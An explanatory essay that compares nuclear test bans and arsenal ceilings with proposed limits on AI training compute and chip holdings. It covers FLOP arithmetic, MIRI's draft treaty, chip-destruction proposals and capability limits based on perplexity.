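# Nuclear test bans and arsenal ceilings as precedents for limits on AI compute

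## The nuclear treaties and the AI limits compared here

Nuclear arms control is the body of agreements by which states have limited how they test, build and deploy nuclear weapons. The first treaty to restrict testing worldwide dates from 1963, and the most recent US–Russian treaty on arsenals expired in February 2026. Test bans restrict an act, setting off a nuclear explosion, while arms limitation treaties restrict the stock of missiles, launchers, bombers and warheads that a state may hold.

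Proposals to limit the computing power ("compute") behind artificial intelligence divide the same way. A training cap would bar developers from training a model with more than a stated amount of computation. A hardware cap would limit how many AI chips a state or company could hold, in total or in one place. Several draft agreements on AI contain one or both caps, and their drafters often cite the nuclear treaties as proof that such limits can work.

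Nuclear arms control is the first place to look for precedents because it is where states have tried hardest to check on each other. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts more than 50 years of international verification and over a dozen nuclear agreements that required it, compared with only two such major agreements in the rest of arms control since the Second World War. Baker expects an AI treaty to face problems familiar from nuclear treaties, since it would have to bind companies as well as governments, protect secrets, and track a whole country's stock of items with civilian uses. But Baker concedes that governments currently care less about AI risk than about nuclear war, and so would accept less cost and intrusion.

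Baker's survey also includes the non-proliferation treaties, under which all but ten states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Those treaties govern which states may have the weapons, while test bans and arsenal ceilings mostly constrain states that already have them and intend to keep them. The position of the United States and China in AI is closer to that of these nuclear-armed states.

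### What a nuclear test is for

A nuclear test is an experiment on a device that works for less than a millionth of a second. Engineers lower the device down a deep shaft (before 1963 they often set it off in the open air), surround it with instruments and detonate it. The instruments transmit their readings just before the explosion destroys them, and chemists later analyze the debris to calculate how much of the nuclear fuel burned. The main result is the yield, the energy of the explosion, measured in kilotons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons. Designers test mainly to find out whether a new design works. A modern warhead has two stages, a small fission bomb and a thermonuclear stage that the fission bomb has to compress and ignite. If the first stage releases slightly too little energy, the second may hardly burn. Weapons laboratories have also tested to confirm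 that older warheads still function, that a fire or a fall will not set one off, and that missiles and electronics survive the radiation. But a state can build a bomb without testing it. The United States dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the design, and tested only the more complicated plutonium bomb beforehand. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) counts more than 2,000 nuclear explosions carried out by states, over half of them American. The last American one was in 1992.

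### What a strategic arsenal consists of

A strategic arsenal is the part of a state's nuclear forces that can reach a distant adversary's homeland. It consists mainly of warheads, which are explosive devices small enough to fit in the back of a truck, and the delivery vehicles that carry them to their targets. The delivery vehicles are usually land-based intercontinental missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers. A missile also needs a launcher, which may be a concrete silo, a tube in a submarine or a large truck. To comply with New START, the last of the US–Russian treaties, the United States planned to deploy 400 land-based missiles, 240 submarine missiles and 60 bombers, a total of 700 delivery vehicles. The number of warheads can't be calculated from that total, because many missiles can carry several warheads, each aimed at its own target. Such a payload is called a MIRV (multiple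 independently targetable reentry vehicle). A Trident II, the American submarine missile, can carry up to eight warheads but usually carries fewer. Both countries also keep warheads in storage, which the treaty ceilings have mostly not covered.

### Nine treaties

Four of the treaties in the table concern tests and five concern arsenals. SALT stands for Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, START for Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, and INF for intermediate-range nuclear forces.

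| Treaty | What it limited | Parties | Entry into force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water; underground tests stayed legal | About 125 states, including the US, Russia and the UK; not France or China | 1963 | In force |
| Threshold Test Ban, 1974 | Underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons | US, Soviet Union (now Russia) | 1990 | In force |
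| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, 1976 | Explosions for civil purposes such as excavation: 150 kilotons each, 1,500 for a group fired together | US, Soviet Union (now Russia) | 1990 | In force |
| Comprehensive Test Ban (CTBT), 1996 | All nuclear explosions, at any yield and for any purpose | 188 signatories | Never | Not in force; monitoring runs provisionally |
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines, frozen at roughly the existing numbers | US, Soviet Union | 1972 | Expired 1977 |
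| SALT II, 1979 | 2,400 strategic delivery vehicles, due to fall to 2,250, with lower ceilings for those carrying MIRVs | US, Soviet Union | Never | Lapsed |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, reduced to zero | US, Soviet Union (later Russia and other successor states) | 1988 | Ended 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | 1,600 strategic delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads, as the treaty counted them | US, Soviet Union (later Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine) | 1994 | Expired 2009 |
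| New START, 2010 | 700 deployed delivery vehicles, 1,550 deployed warheads and 800 launchers and bombers in all | US, Russia | 2011 | Expired February 2026 |

SALT I also produced a separate treaty on missile defenses, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which lasted until the United States left it in 2002. The START and New START ceilings limited only quantity. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that treaties of this type let states keep producing the weapon. The INF Treaty went further and abolished a whole class of missiles, though one could equally call it a ceiling of zero.

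States can also largely observe a treaty that never enters into force. The United States and the Soviet Union largely kept to SALT II for years without ratifying it. The CTBT can enter into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, have not. Yet in October 2026 the Arms Control Association reported that no state was openly violating the ban, though the United States had accused China and Russia of very small secret tests. Without those nine ratifications, states cannot use the treaty's full legal mechanisms, most importantly on-site inspections.

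Three of the four test treaties are formally in force, and none of the five arsenal treaties is. Some of the arsenal treaties expired at the end of a fixed term, so this count is a poor measure of which kind worked better.

### How developers train a large AI model

A large language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training sets the weights, which start out random and produce gibberish. In pre-training, the computer has the model predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a batch of text, compares the predictions with the actual text, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved them. It repeats this through trillions of tokens. In post-training, developers train the model further on examples and on graded practice at tasks such as programming. Until about September 2024, most language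 models used a hundred times more compute in pre-training than in post-training, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps the main public estimates of AI compute. Newer methods for teaching models to reason have made it worth using much more compute in post-training. For the purposes of a cap, a training run is any computation that produces a model or substantially changes one.

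The unit for the size of a run is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication on a chip. A common rule of thumb for pre-training is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens.

The six comes from simple bookkeeping. Using a weight on a token takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the weight takes about twice as much again. Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. (For models that use only some of their weights on each token, the formula counts only those.)

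Training runs have grown considerably since. The largest that Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4, released in 2025 by Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That record is probably out of date. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forecast on the forum LessWrong, puts a leading model of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Developers have mostly not published their own figures, so 10²⁷ FLOP is a fair but rough figure for a frontier run today.

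No single chip could do this in a human lifetime. AI chips are processors built to do huge numbers of simple operations at once. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, cost about $34,000, and that a chip of this sort draws around 1,000 watts at full load. Developers wire thousands of chips together into a cluster, with connections fast enough for them to work on one computation. They split the weights among the chips, because a large model does not fit on one, and they split the text so that many copies of the model can train on different batches at once. After each batch, the chips combine their corrections and every copy updates to the same new weights. The chips exchange so much data that the connections matter nearly as much as the chips themselves.

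Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak performance of one H100 chip. Epoch AI estimates from satellite images, permits and company disclosures that the largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has a capacity of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents and draws 1,246 megawatts for its computing equipment. The record in mid-2024 was around 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings with a common owner or operator as one data center whether or not a network joins them, so a data center is not necessarily a single cluster. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Epoch AI also cautions that a whole site may not be working on a single training run.

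The stock of chips and the size of a run are connected by one more piece of arithmetic:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each × share of peak achieved × time in seconds.

The conversion in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) implies a peak of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for each H100-equivalent, using the short 8-bit numbers that recent chips handle fastest. If a developer gets a third of that in practice, 1.5 million H100-equivalents perform about 10²¹ operations a second and finish a run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 15 days. With 100,000 H100-equivalents, the same number of FLOP takes about seven and a half months. Both times would roughly double with 16-bit numbers, which developers also use.

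Training produces a file of weights. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive that anyone can buy. Whoever has a copy can run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train it, and can train it further.

### Which nuclear record for which AI limit

The test bans and the arsenal treaties may each be the better guide to different AI limits, or to different parts of the same limit. If we match them by form, the test bans would be the precedent for training caps, because a training run is an act, like a test explosion, and the arsenal treaties would be the precedent for hardware caps, because chips are countable objects, like missiles. Proposals for AI agreements often borrow from the nuclear record without settling whether that match holds. It might hold for some features of a treaty, such as how the parties set a threshold,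 and fail for others, such as how they catch a violation. Some practices from the arsenal treaties might suit training caps better than anything in the test bans, and some nuclear practices may have no use in AI.

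## Limits on events and limits on inventories

An event limit is a rule about acts. It names a kind of act, such as a nuclear explosion, and sets a maximum size for each one. The maximum can be zero, as in the CTBT. An inventory limit is a rule about possessions. It names a kind of object, such as a missile launcher, and sets a maximum number that a party may hold at any one time. With c and C as the two maximums, the rules are

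event limit: size of each event ≤ c

inventory limit: number held on any date ≤ C

An event limit applies to each event separately. A state that has already set off fifty explosions below a yield threshold may set off fifty more, unless the treaty also has an annual quota, and none of the four test treaties has one. An inventory limit applies to the total a party holds, so a party at the ceiling has to scrap an old missile before it deploys a new one. A state with too many missiles can return to compliance by destroying some, but a state that conducts a prohibited test cannot undo the explosion or erase what its designers learned from it.

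Textbooks on arms control usually draw a different distinction, between quantitative limits (how many weapons a state may have) and qualitative limits (what kinds it may develop or own). The online course *How to control?* by the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium classes New START as quantitative and the INF Treaty as qualitative, because the INF Treaty applied to missiles of a particular range. This distinction only partly matches the one between event limits and inventory limits. The two match for the CTBT, an event limit that controls quality, and for New START, an inventory limit that controls numbers. But the INF Treaty was an inventory limit on a type of weapon, and the Partial Test Ban was an event limit that did little to control either quality or numbers. It ended the fallout from American, Soviet and British tests, but weapons designers could continue testing underground.

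### The argument for test bans

The classic argument for a test ban is that new warhead designs need explosive tests and other states can detect those tests, so a ban freezes warhead design even though it removes no existing warheads. This claim appears in the CTBT's preamble, which refers to "constraining the development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons."

A freeze favors whoever is ahead. Prager and Córdova Carrizales (2026) report in *Does nuclear stockpile stewardship’s science diminish global security?* that American policymakers have defended the test ban partly because it preserves the lead the United States gained from its own tests. The United States has carried out 1,030 tests, Russia 715, France 210, and Britain and China 45 each. The specialists in Losey's *Experts* (2025) said that if the United States resumed full tests, other states would follow and get a chance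 to catch up.

The simplest nuclear bombs can work without a prior test explosion. Little Boy, the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima, was a gun-type weapon, which fires one piece of uranium into another to start an explosive chain reaction. Carr (2020), in *Why wasn't Little Boy tested?*, explains that Los Alamos had tested every component and that laboratory experiments had already shown that an explosive reaction would occur. The laboratory also had no uranium to spare for a trial, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Tale of Two Bomb Designs*. The plutonium bomb was harder to get right because conventional explosives had to squeeze its core inward evenly. The director of the 1945 plutonium test wrote that no one wanted the first trial to take place over enemy territory, where a failure would have given Japan the plutonium.

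South Africa later relied on the gun-type design too. It built five complete weapons, a demonstration device and one weapon it never finished, according to Kelley (2020), in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*. Its engineers expected yields of 14 to 19 kilotons. They had planned a full test for 1978, but a Soviet satellite found the test site in July 1977, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies records in *South Africa’s Nuclear Weapons Program*, and no one has ever confirmed that South Africa tested a weapon. Most analysts believe that Israel also has nuclear weapons, and it has never acknowledged a test. (Some attribute to Israel a flash that an American satellite recorded near the South Atlantic in 1979.)

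The first premise holds up much better for advanced weapons. A committee of the National Research Council, in *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), judged that a country with no test experience could confidently build a single-stage fission weapon if it had the material, but would need tests of several kilotons before it could trust a two-stage thermonuclear weapon. Even Russia and China, despite their experience, would probably need several such tests to deploy a new type of strategic weapon outside the range of designs they had already tried. This need for tests makes designers conservative. The French government, for example, said in 2008 that it could not guarantee even identical copies of its old warheads without testing. For the replacements, it chose a deliberately robust design that it had validated in its last test series in 1995.

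The second premise, that other states can detect tests, depends on yield, and physics gives the argument some support. The table summarizes the committee's view of which tests a state could hide and what an experienced weapon state might gain from them. A boosted weapon is a fission bomb with a little fusion fuel added to raise its yield.

| Yield | Could a state hide it? | What an experienced state might gain |
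|---|---|---|
| None (subcritical experiment) | The CTBT allows it | Data on materials, limited insight into boosted designs |
| Under 1 ton | Probably | Safety checks, corrections to computer models, some simple designs |
| 1 to 100 tons | Perhaps, depending on the place | Weapons with yields well below a kiloton |
| 100 tons to 1 kiloton | Probably not, unless it muffled the explosion | Compact weapons of up to a kiloton, some untried fission designs |
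| 1 to 10 kilotons | Unlikely | Low-yield boosted and thermonuclear weapons |
| Over 10 kilotons | No | New boosted and thermonuclear designs at full yield |

A state would learn the most from the tests that are easiest to detect. A state that cheated could still learn something from explosions small enough to hide. The United States alleges that China carried out a very small test in June 2020, and the Arms Control Association describes the seismic data on it as inconclusive. But the committee could not identify any significant advantage from testing below one ton.

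### Maintaining and changing warheads without tests

Warheads have changed since the 1990s, mainly because of stockpile stewardship, the American program for keeping them in working order without exploding any. If both premises held completely, they would not have changed. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), President Clinton set the policy for stewardship in 1993, during a voluntary U.S. moratorium on tests. The program now employs about 8,100 scientists and 13,200 engineers.

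Its staff inspect stored warheads for signs of age and replace parts. They also run experiments that reproduce parts of a nuclear explosion. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes the main kinds of experiment. In a hydrodynamic experiment, explosives compress a substitute metal until it flows like a liquid. A subcritical experiment compresses real plutonium in the same way but never reaches a self-sustaining chain reaction, so it causes no nuclear explosion and does not breach the CTBT. Giant lasers reproduce the temperatures and pressures of the later stages. Scientists then check their computer models against these results and the records of past tests, and use the models to judge whether an aged or altered warhead would still work. El Capitan, the program's largest supercomputer, runs classified three-dimensional simulations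 of whole weapons, according to Hoagland, an official of the agency in charge of American warheads.

Prager and Córdova Carrizales call the program a work-around. They argue that the United States now learns more about nuclear explosions from this science than it did from the explosions themselves, and that this defeats the purpose of the ban. The agency's head, Brandon Williams, gives them some support. In his April 2026 testimony to Congress, *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* (2026), he said the agency was designing "novel and advanced capabilities" and aimed to demonstrate new systems within two years. The agency is already on course to produce a new submarine warhead, the W93, in the mid-2030s.

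The ban can still constrain design even if states build new warheads without testing them. The National Research Council's committee expected weapon states to build new warheads from ideas they had already tested, and claimed that designs they could deploy with confidence would stay within the range of past tests. Prager and Córdova Carrizales come close to conceding this when they warn that significant design changes could create pressure for new tests. From the other side, the Heritage Foundation's *Keeping Nuclear Testing on the Table* argues that explosions of one or two kilotons would still teach the United States valuable things about its aging stockpile. Neither argument would make much sense if simulation had fully replaced testing. Better computers may have let designers move further from what they have tested since the committee wrote in 2012, but how much further is not public.

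Under a test ban, states can still improve weapons close to the ones they have tested, but more ambitious designs are risky because states cannot test them.

### The argument for ceilings

Ceilings mean fewer weapons, which would do less harm in a war and leave more money for other uses. They also make an adversary's future force easier to predict. Missiles take years to build, so planners prepare for the force an adversary might have a decade later. A cautious planner who expects between 1,000 and 3,000 missiles prepares for 3,000. The adversary sees the buildup and responds, and both sides end up with forces that neither originally wanted. A ceiling of 1,600 that each side can check rules out most of that range and removes much of the reason to build.

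It is harder to tell whether this makes war less likely. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis's observation that a theory of arms control meant to prevent war needs a theory of what causes war. A small force that an enemy could destroy in a surprise attack may be more dangerous than a larger one that could survive it.

Critics usually object that ceilings shift competition from numbers to quality. Under SALT, both superpowers put several warheads on many of their permitted missiles. Under New START, Russia replaced old Soviet missiles with new ones designed to get past missile defenses, and planned versions with multiple warheads. The National Research Council's committee describes this as an effort to transform the quality of Russian forces while further cuts in their number were expected.

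The pattern is real, but it is weak evidence that ceilings cause competition in quality. Russia's old missiles were wearing out, so it would have needed new ones anyway. Competition also moved to weapons that the ceilings did not cover. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), from CISSM, a security studies center at the University of Maryland, links the American pursuit of missile defenses and precise conventional weapons to Russian and Chinese efforts to offset American power. Improvements in quality are also not always bad for stability. China's move from fixed to mobile missiles made its force easier to hide and so less tempting to attack.

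Test bans have the opposite gap, because a state that cannot test new designs can still build as many of the old ones as it likes. China stopped acknowledged testing in 1996 but has never been subject to a ceiling, and Williams cites projections that it could have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

### Hard cases

A yield threshold, such as the 150-kiloton rule for underground tests, is an event limit with c above zero. It constrains quality only if designers need explosions larger than c. Judging by the committee's table, a one-kiloton threshold would have constrained quality much more than a 150-kiloton one.

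A ban on missile flight tests is also an event limit, but it is meant to restrict the quality of an inventory. SALT II included a partial ban, which allowed each side to flight-test only one new type of land-based intercontinental missile. Like a nuclear test ban, a flight-test ban assumes that new designs need testing, which is probably truer of missiles than of nuclear warheads. Failed flights delayed Russia's Bulava submarine missile, and China's JL-2 also had problems. A complete ban would also gradually reduce confidence in existing missiles, since crews could no longer fire one occasionally to see if it works.

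A treaty that sets the permitted number at zero imposes an inventory limit with C = 0. The EU consortium calls total elimination a quantitative approach but files the INF Treaty under qualitative limits. Both labels are fair, because the treaty defined a class of missiles by a property and then allowed none of them. It also banned their production and flight tests. A party with no permitted missiles has no legitimate reason to make or fly one, so a ceiling of zero is easier to combine with event limits than a ceiling of 700 is.

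A cut-off of fissile material production is harder to classify. Fissile material is the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that makes a bomb explode, and diplomats have discussed a treaty to end its production for weapons since the 1990s without concluding one. The cut-off is an event limit because production is an act. But production is continuous and takes place in a large plant, unlike the single moment of an explosion, and the cut-off's purpose is to stop an inventory from growing. It would leave existing stocks alone, so the United States could still turn the plutonium it already has into new warhead cores. Los Alamos plans to make at least 100 of these cores by the end of 2028.

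The last hard case is a cap on AI cluster size, which limits how many chips may work together in one place. It is an inventory limit, though an owner may have any number of clusters, but its main effect is on events. At the efficiency assumed earlier, a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about six years for a run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. No rule forbids such a run, but few developers would start one. The cap works only if clusters cannot share a run over long-distance connections.

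### Training caps and hardware caps

The EU consortium argues in *Theoretical foundations* that AI undermines traditional quantitative arms control, and according to its course, nobody can count the autonomous functions in a weapon. Compute limits avoid this problem because they apply to things that can be measured. Lamberth and Scharre list restrictions on computing hardware among the ways states might make an AI agreement verifiable.

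A training cap limits events, as a nuclear test ban does, with size measured in FLOP rather than kilotons. But it also limits production, because a training run produces the model itself as well as knowledge that developers can use later. A nuclear test destroys the device and leaves only knowledge, which designers apply to weapons built later in factories that a test ban does not restrict.

The first premise of the test-ban argument is stronger for AI in one respect. A model's weights do not exist until some computation has produced them, however well the developer understands the planned model. AI therefore has no counterpart to the Hiroshima bomb, which engineers could trust after testing only its parts.

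In one respect, a compute cap would limit AI developers less than a test ban limits nuclear designers. A nuclear designer who improves a simulation still can't confirm it with a full-scale explosion, while a developer who finds a better training method can use it in a run below the cap and get a better model immediately. Small experimental runs would play the role of subcritical experiments, but their results would go straight into usable products. Baker notes that a compute threshold would ideally change as algorithms become more efficient, so that it kept covering high-risk development. A fixed cap might slow progress considerably, but it would not hold models at one level of ability.

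After a secret nuclear test, a state still has to manufacture warheads and fit them to missiles, which gives other states time to respond. But a developer can copy a model and put it to work as soon as a secret training run ends. Catching an illegal run while it is still going on is therefore worth much more than catching an illegal test a day after the explosion.

A hardware cap is an inventory limit, like a missile ceiling, but it restricts more activities. A missile ceiling limits finished weapons and does not restrict the laboratories and factories that produce them. AI developers use chips to run experiments, train models and then run those models for users, so a hardware cap limits both the making of models and their use.

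With 1.5 million H100-equivalents, a state could perform about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, enough for 24 training runs of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP or a single run 24 times as large. The cap would allow either. Running a model takes about two FLOP per weight for each token, a third of what training on that token requires. If a model used a trillion weights per token, the same chips could produce at most 500 million tokens a second, enough for ten million copies running at 50 tokens a second each. Real systems would produce fewer because generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does. The owner can also switch chips from serving customers to training a new model within days, so a cap on chips limits both activities but does not determine how much of each takes place.

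## How AI proposals use the nuclear precedents

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the fullest attempts to write compute limits as treaty text. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The paper proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, sets out the coalition's rules article by article, and names earlier treaties that did something similar. The draft appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026.

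### The MIRI draft

The draft combines a training cap with control over where chips may be.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval in advance and is open to monitoring |
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Not allowed, apart from special exceptions |
| Post-training run above 10²³ FLOP | Not allowed, apart from special exceptions |
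| Cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit |

Any further training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training.

These thresholds are very low by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A frontier run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP is 1,300 times that cap. Colossus 2, at the 10²¹ operations a second worked out earlier, would pass it in about 17 minutes. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and because better methods keep producing more capable models from the same amount of compute. They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but developers can't reliably predict a model's abilities before they train it.

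The chip rule is meant to make the training cap enforceable. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. At half their peak 8-bit speed, sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. A developer who wanted to break the cap in a reasonable time would therefore need a larger cluster, and the draft requires larger clusters to be where inspectors can check what they are computing. Chips in separate buildings count as one cluster if fast connections join them or if they work on the same job.

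Under the proposed agreement, a party may own any number of chips as long as it declares the clusters. Companies may keep running existing models on them, and factories may keep producing chips under monitoring. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state that abandoned the agreement could start a prohibited training run quickly, whereas a state that had dismantled its chips and chip factories might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They accepted this risk to keep today's AI services available.

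### The treaties that MIRI cites

Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and its 150-kiloton limit as a precedent for the training cap. They argue that a numerical limit prevents disputes over vague wording. They also see the two limits as similar in purpose, since the treaty was meant to hinder states from developing the most destructive warheads and larger training runs produce more capable models.

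The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is a good precedent for setting a numerical limit, but a poor one for setting a limit as strict as MIRI's. Its limit of 150 kilotons is ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb and still let designers test new thermonuclear weapons. MIRI's cap would stop all frontier AI training. It is closer in severity to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which the commentary on the training article doesn't mention.

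Scher and colleagues cite treaties on weapons inventories as precedents for a limit below the current maximum. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships, the largest warships of the time. START I required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than 4,000 warheads each. Both treaties show that states will sometimes agree to give up weapons they already have.

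But unlike scrapping battleships, capping training leaves existing systems in place, including models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP before the agreement. Developers have published the weights of many such models, and Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement could stop people from using them. They therefore added the separate limit on post-training, which is meant to prevent large modifications of old models. The Threshold Test Ban is the closer match on this point, because it also left in place the warheads developed with bigger tests.

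The chip register follows its precedents more closely. Under START I, the parties exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their declared strategic weapons, and the members of the Washington treaty exchanged lists of their capital ships with tonnage. MIRI would give parties 120 days to list every cluster above the threshold, with its location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Parties would then update the list at least every 90 days. START I also made monitoring easier by barring parties from keeping intercontinental missiles at space-launch sites. Scher and colleagues adapt this rule by asking parties to avoid mixing AI chips with unrelated computers, though they acknowledge that the burden may outweigh the benefit.

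The register would be harder to check than START I's because it would list groups of as few as 16 chips, which fit in a cabinet, while a missile silo is visible from space. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centers with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

One way around this is to start with the large sites. Scher and colleagues discuss a variant in which parties would declare data centers above 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days, those above 10,000 in the following 30 days, and smaller ones after that. They cite as a precedent the Partial Test Ban, which left underground tests legal because states had difficulty detecting them. They worry that declaring sites in stages would give states time to hide chips. The Partial Test Ban also suggests that the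 later stages may never come. States took another 33 years to agree on a ban that covered underground tests, and that ban is still not in force.

Scher and colleagues are careful about what all this proves. They write that precedents show that states can adopt such measures, not that the measures will work for AI. Scher has also compared a US–China deal to the START treaties in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*

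### Why the MIRI draft restricts research

A large part of the draft has no model in the test bans. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year as training methods improve. If that continued,

FLOP needed after t years = FLOP needed today ÷ 3ᵗ.

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP could then produce a model as capable as a current one trained with 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP after about six and a half years. The cluster size inspectors have to watch would shrink at the same rate, from 16 H100-equivalents to 1 after two and a half years. To prevent this, the draft prohibits research that advances AI toward superintelligence and restricts approved runs to techniques on an official list.

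The CTBT has nothing like this, and it permits research such as stockpile stewardship. A training cap that copied only the test bans would probably lose much of its effect within a decade. The loss might be slower than the formula implies, because researchers partly depend on large runs to discover better methods.

### The earlier version

An earlier version of the agreement appears in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same training caps and 16-chip rule, and its notes already refer to the Partial Test Ban, the Washington treaty and START I. But its training article has no list of approved techniques, and its rules for approving a run are looser. The developer may go ahead if the agency in charge doesn't respond within 30 days, whereas the later draft requires written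 approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.

The two versions also rely on different institutional models. The earlier one would create an international agency with a council of 15 states that decides mostly by majority vote. Its notes cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, and the organization that oversees the chemical weapons ban. The later version gives the United States and China a veto each and expects both to do much of the checking themselves. Scher and colleagues cite the INF and START treaties for this approach, because each side verified the other's compliance. The agency in the earlier version would keep information about declared runs to itself unless it found a violation, while the later version would have that information passed to the American and Chinese governments.

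### A global cap and a bonfire of chips

A global compute cap is also the core of the proposed Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC). A global cap can apply to every training run, wherever it takes place, or to the world's total compute. The first is an event limit like MIRI's. The second would be an inventory limit, but states would have to divide a single total among themselves. None of the nine nuclear treaties used this kind of limit, and the SALT and START ceilings gave each party its own number.

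The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested a cruder deal in which the United States and China would each destroy a fraction of their chips once AI reached some level of ability. This would be simpler to verify because inspectors can easily confirm that a chip no longer works, but can't easily tell what a working chip is computing. Greenblatt thinks a comprehensive agreement would probably be better if states carried it out well, since it would leave chips available for safety research and ordinary business.

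In the replies, one commenter recommended START and New START as possible analogies. Another called the analogy bad because surplus warheads are nearly useless to an economy, while even old chips can do valuable work. That difference means states would give up more economically by destroying chips, but the START treaties could still be a useful guide to how states verify destruction.

One larger difference is that START I set the same ceilings for both sides, whereas cutting equal fractions preserves whatever lead one side has. If one country has ten times as many chips as the other, it still has ten times as many after both destroy 90%. The Washington Naval Treaty is a closer precedent on this point because it fixed a ratio, allowing Japan three tons of capital ships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. The other larger difference is that START I's ceilings stayed in force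 after the cuts, so a party at the limit could not simply build replacements. A one-time destruction of chips sets no lasting ceiling, so a country that destroyed half its chips and then doubled its remaining stock in a year would be back where it started.

The deal also depends on a good count beforehand. If a country hides a share u of its chips and destroys a fraction f of the rest, it keeps

u + (1 − f)(1 − u)

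of its original stock. With 5% hidden and a 90% cut, it keeps 14.5% instead of 10%, or nearly half as many again as the deal intended. With a 40% cut, roughly what START I required in warheads, it keeps 62% instead of 60%. Hidden stocks therefore matter much more in deep cuts than in moderate ones. Greenblatt expects that intelligence agencies could estimate the other side's total to within 5%. One reply doubted this and pointed out that two published estimates of the AI chips Huawei made in 2025 differ by 50%.

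### Limits on capability

The leading AI companies have proposed limits of their own, which apply neither to the size of a training run nor to the number of chips. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's hope that it could "inform shared safety standards." OpenAI measures perplexity after pre-training, on internal code that it keeps out of the training data. For each token, the model gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next. Then

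loss = average of −ln p

perplexity = e^loss.

A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) puts the loss of OpenAI's models at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when they began to solve open problems in mathematics. Perplexity therefore fell from 2.7 to 2.1.

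Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a plan in which laboratories would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. A laboratory would cross a limit only after its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone.

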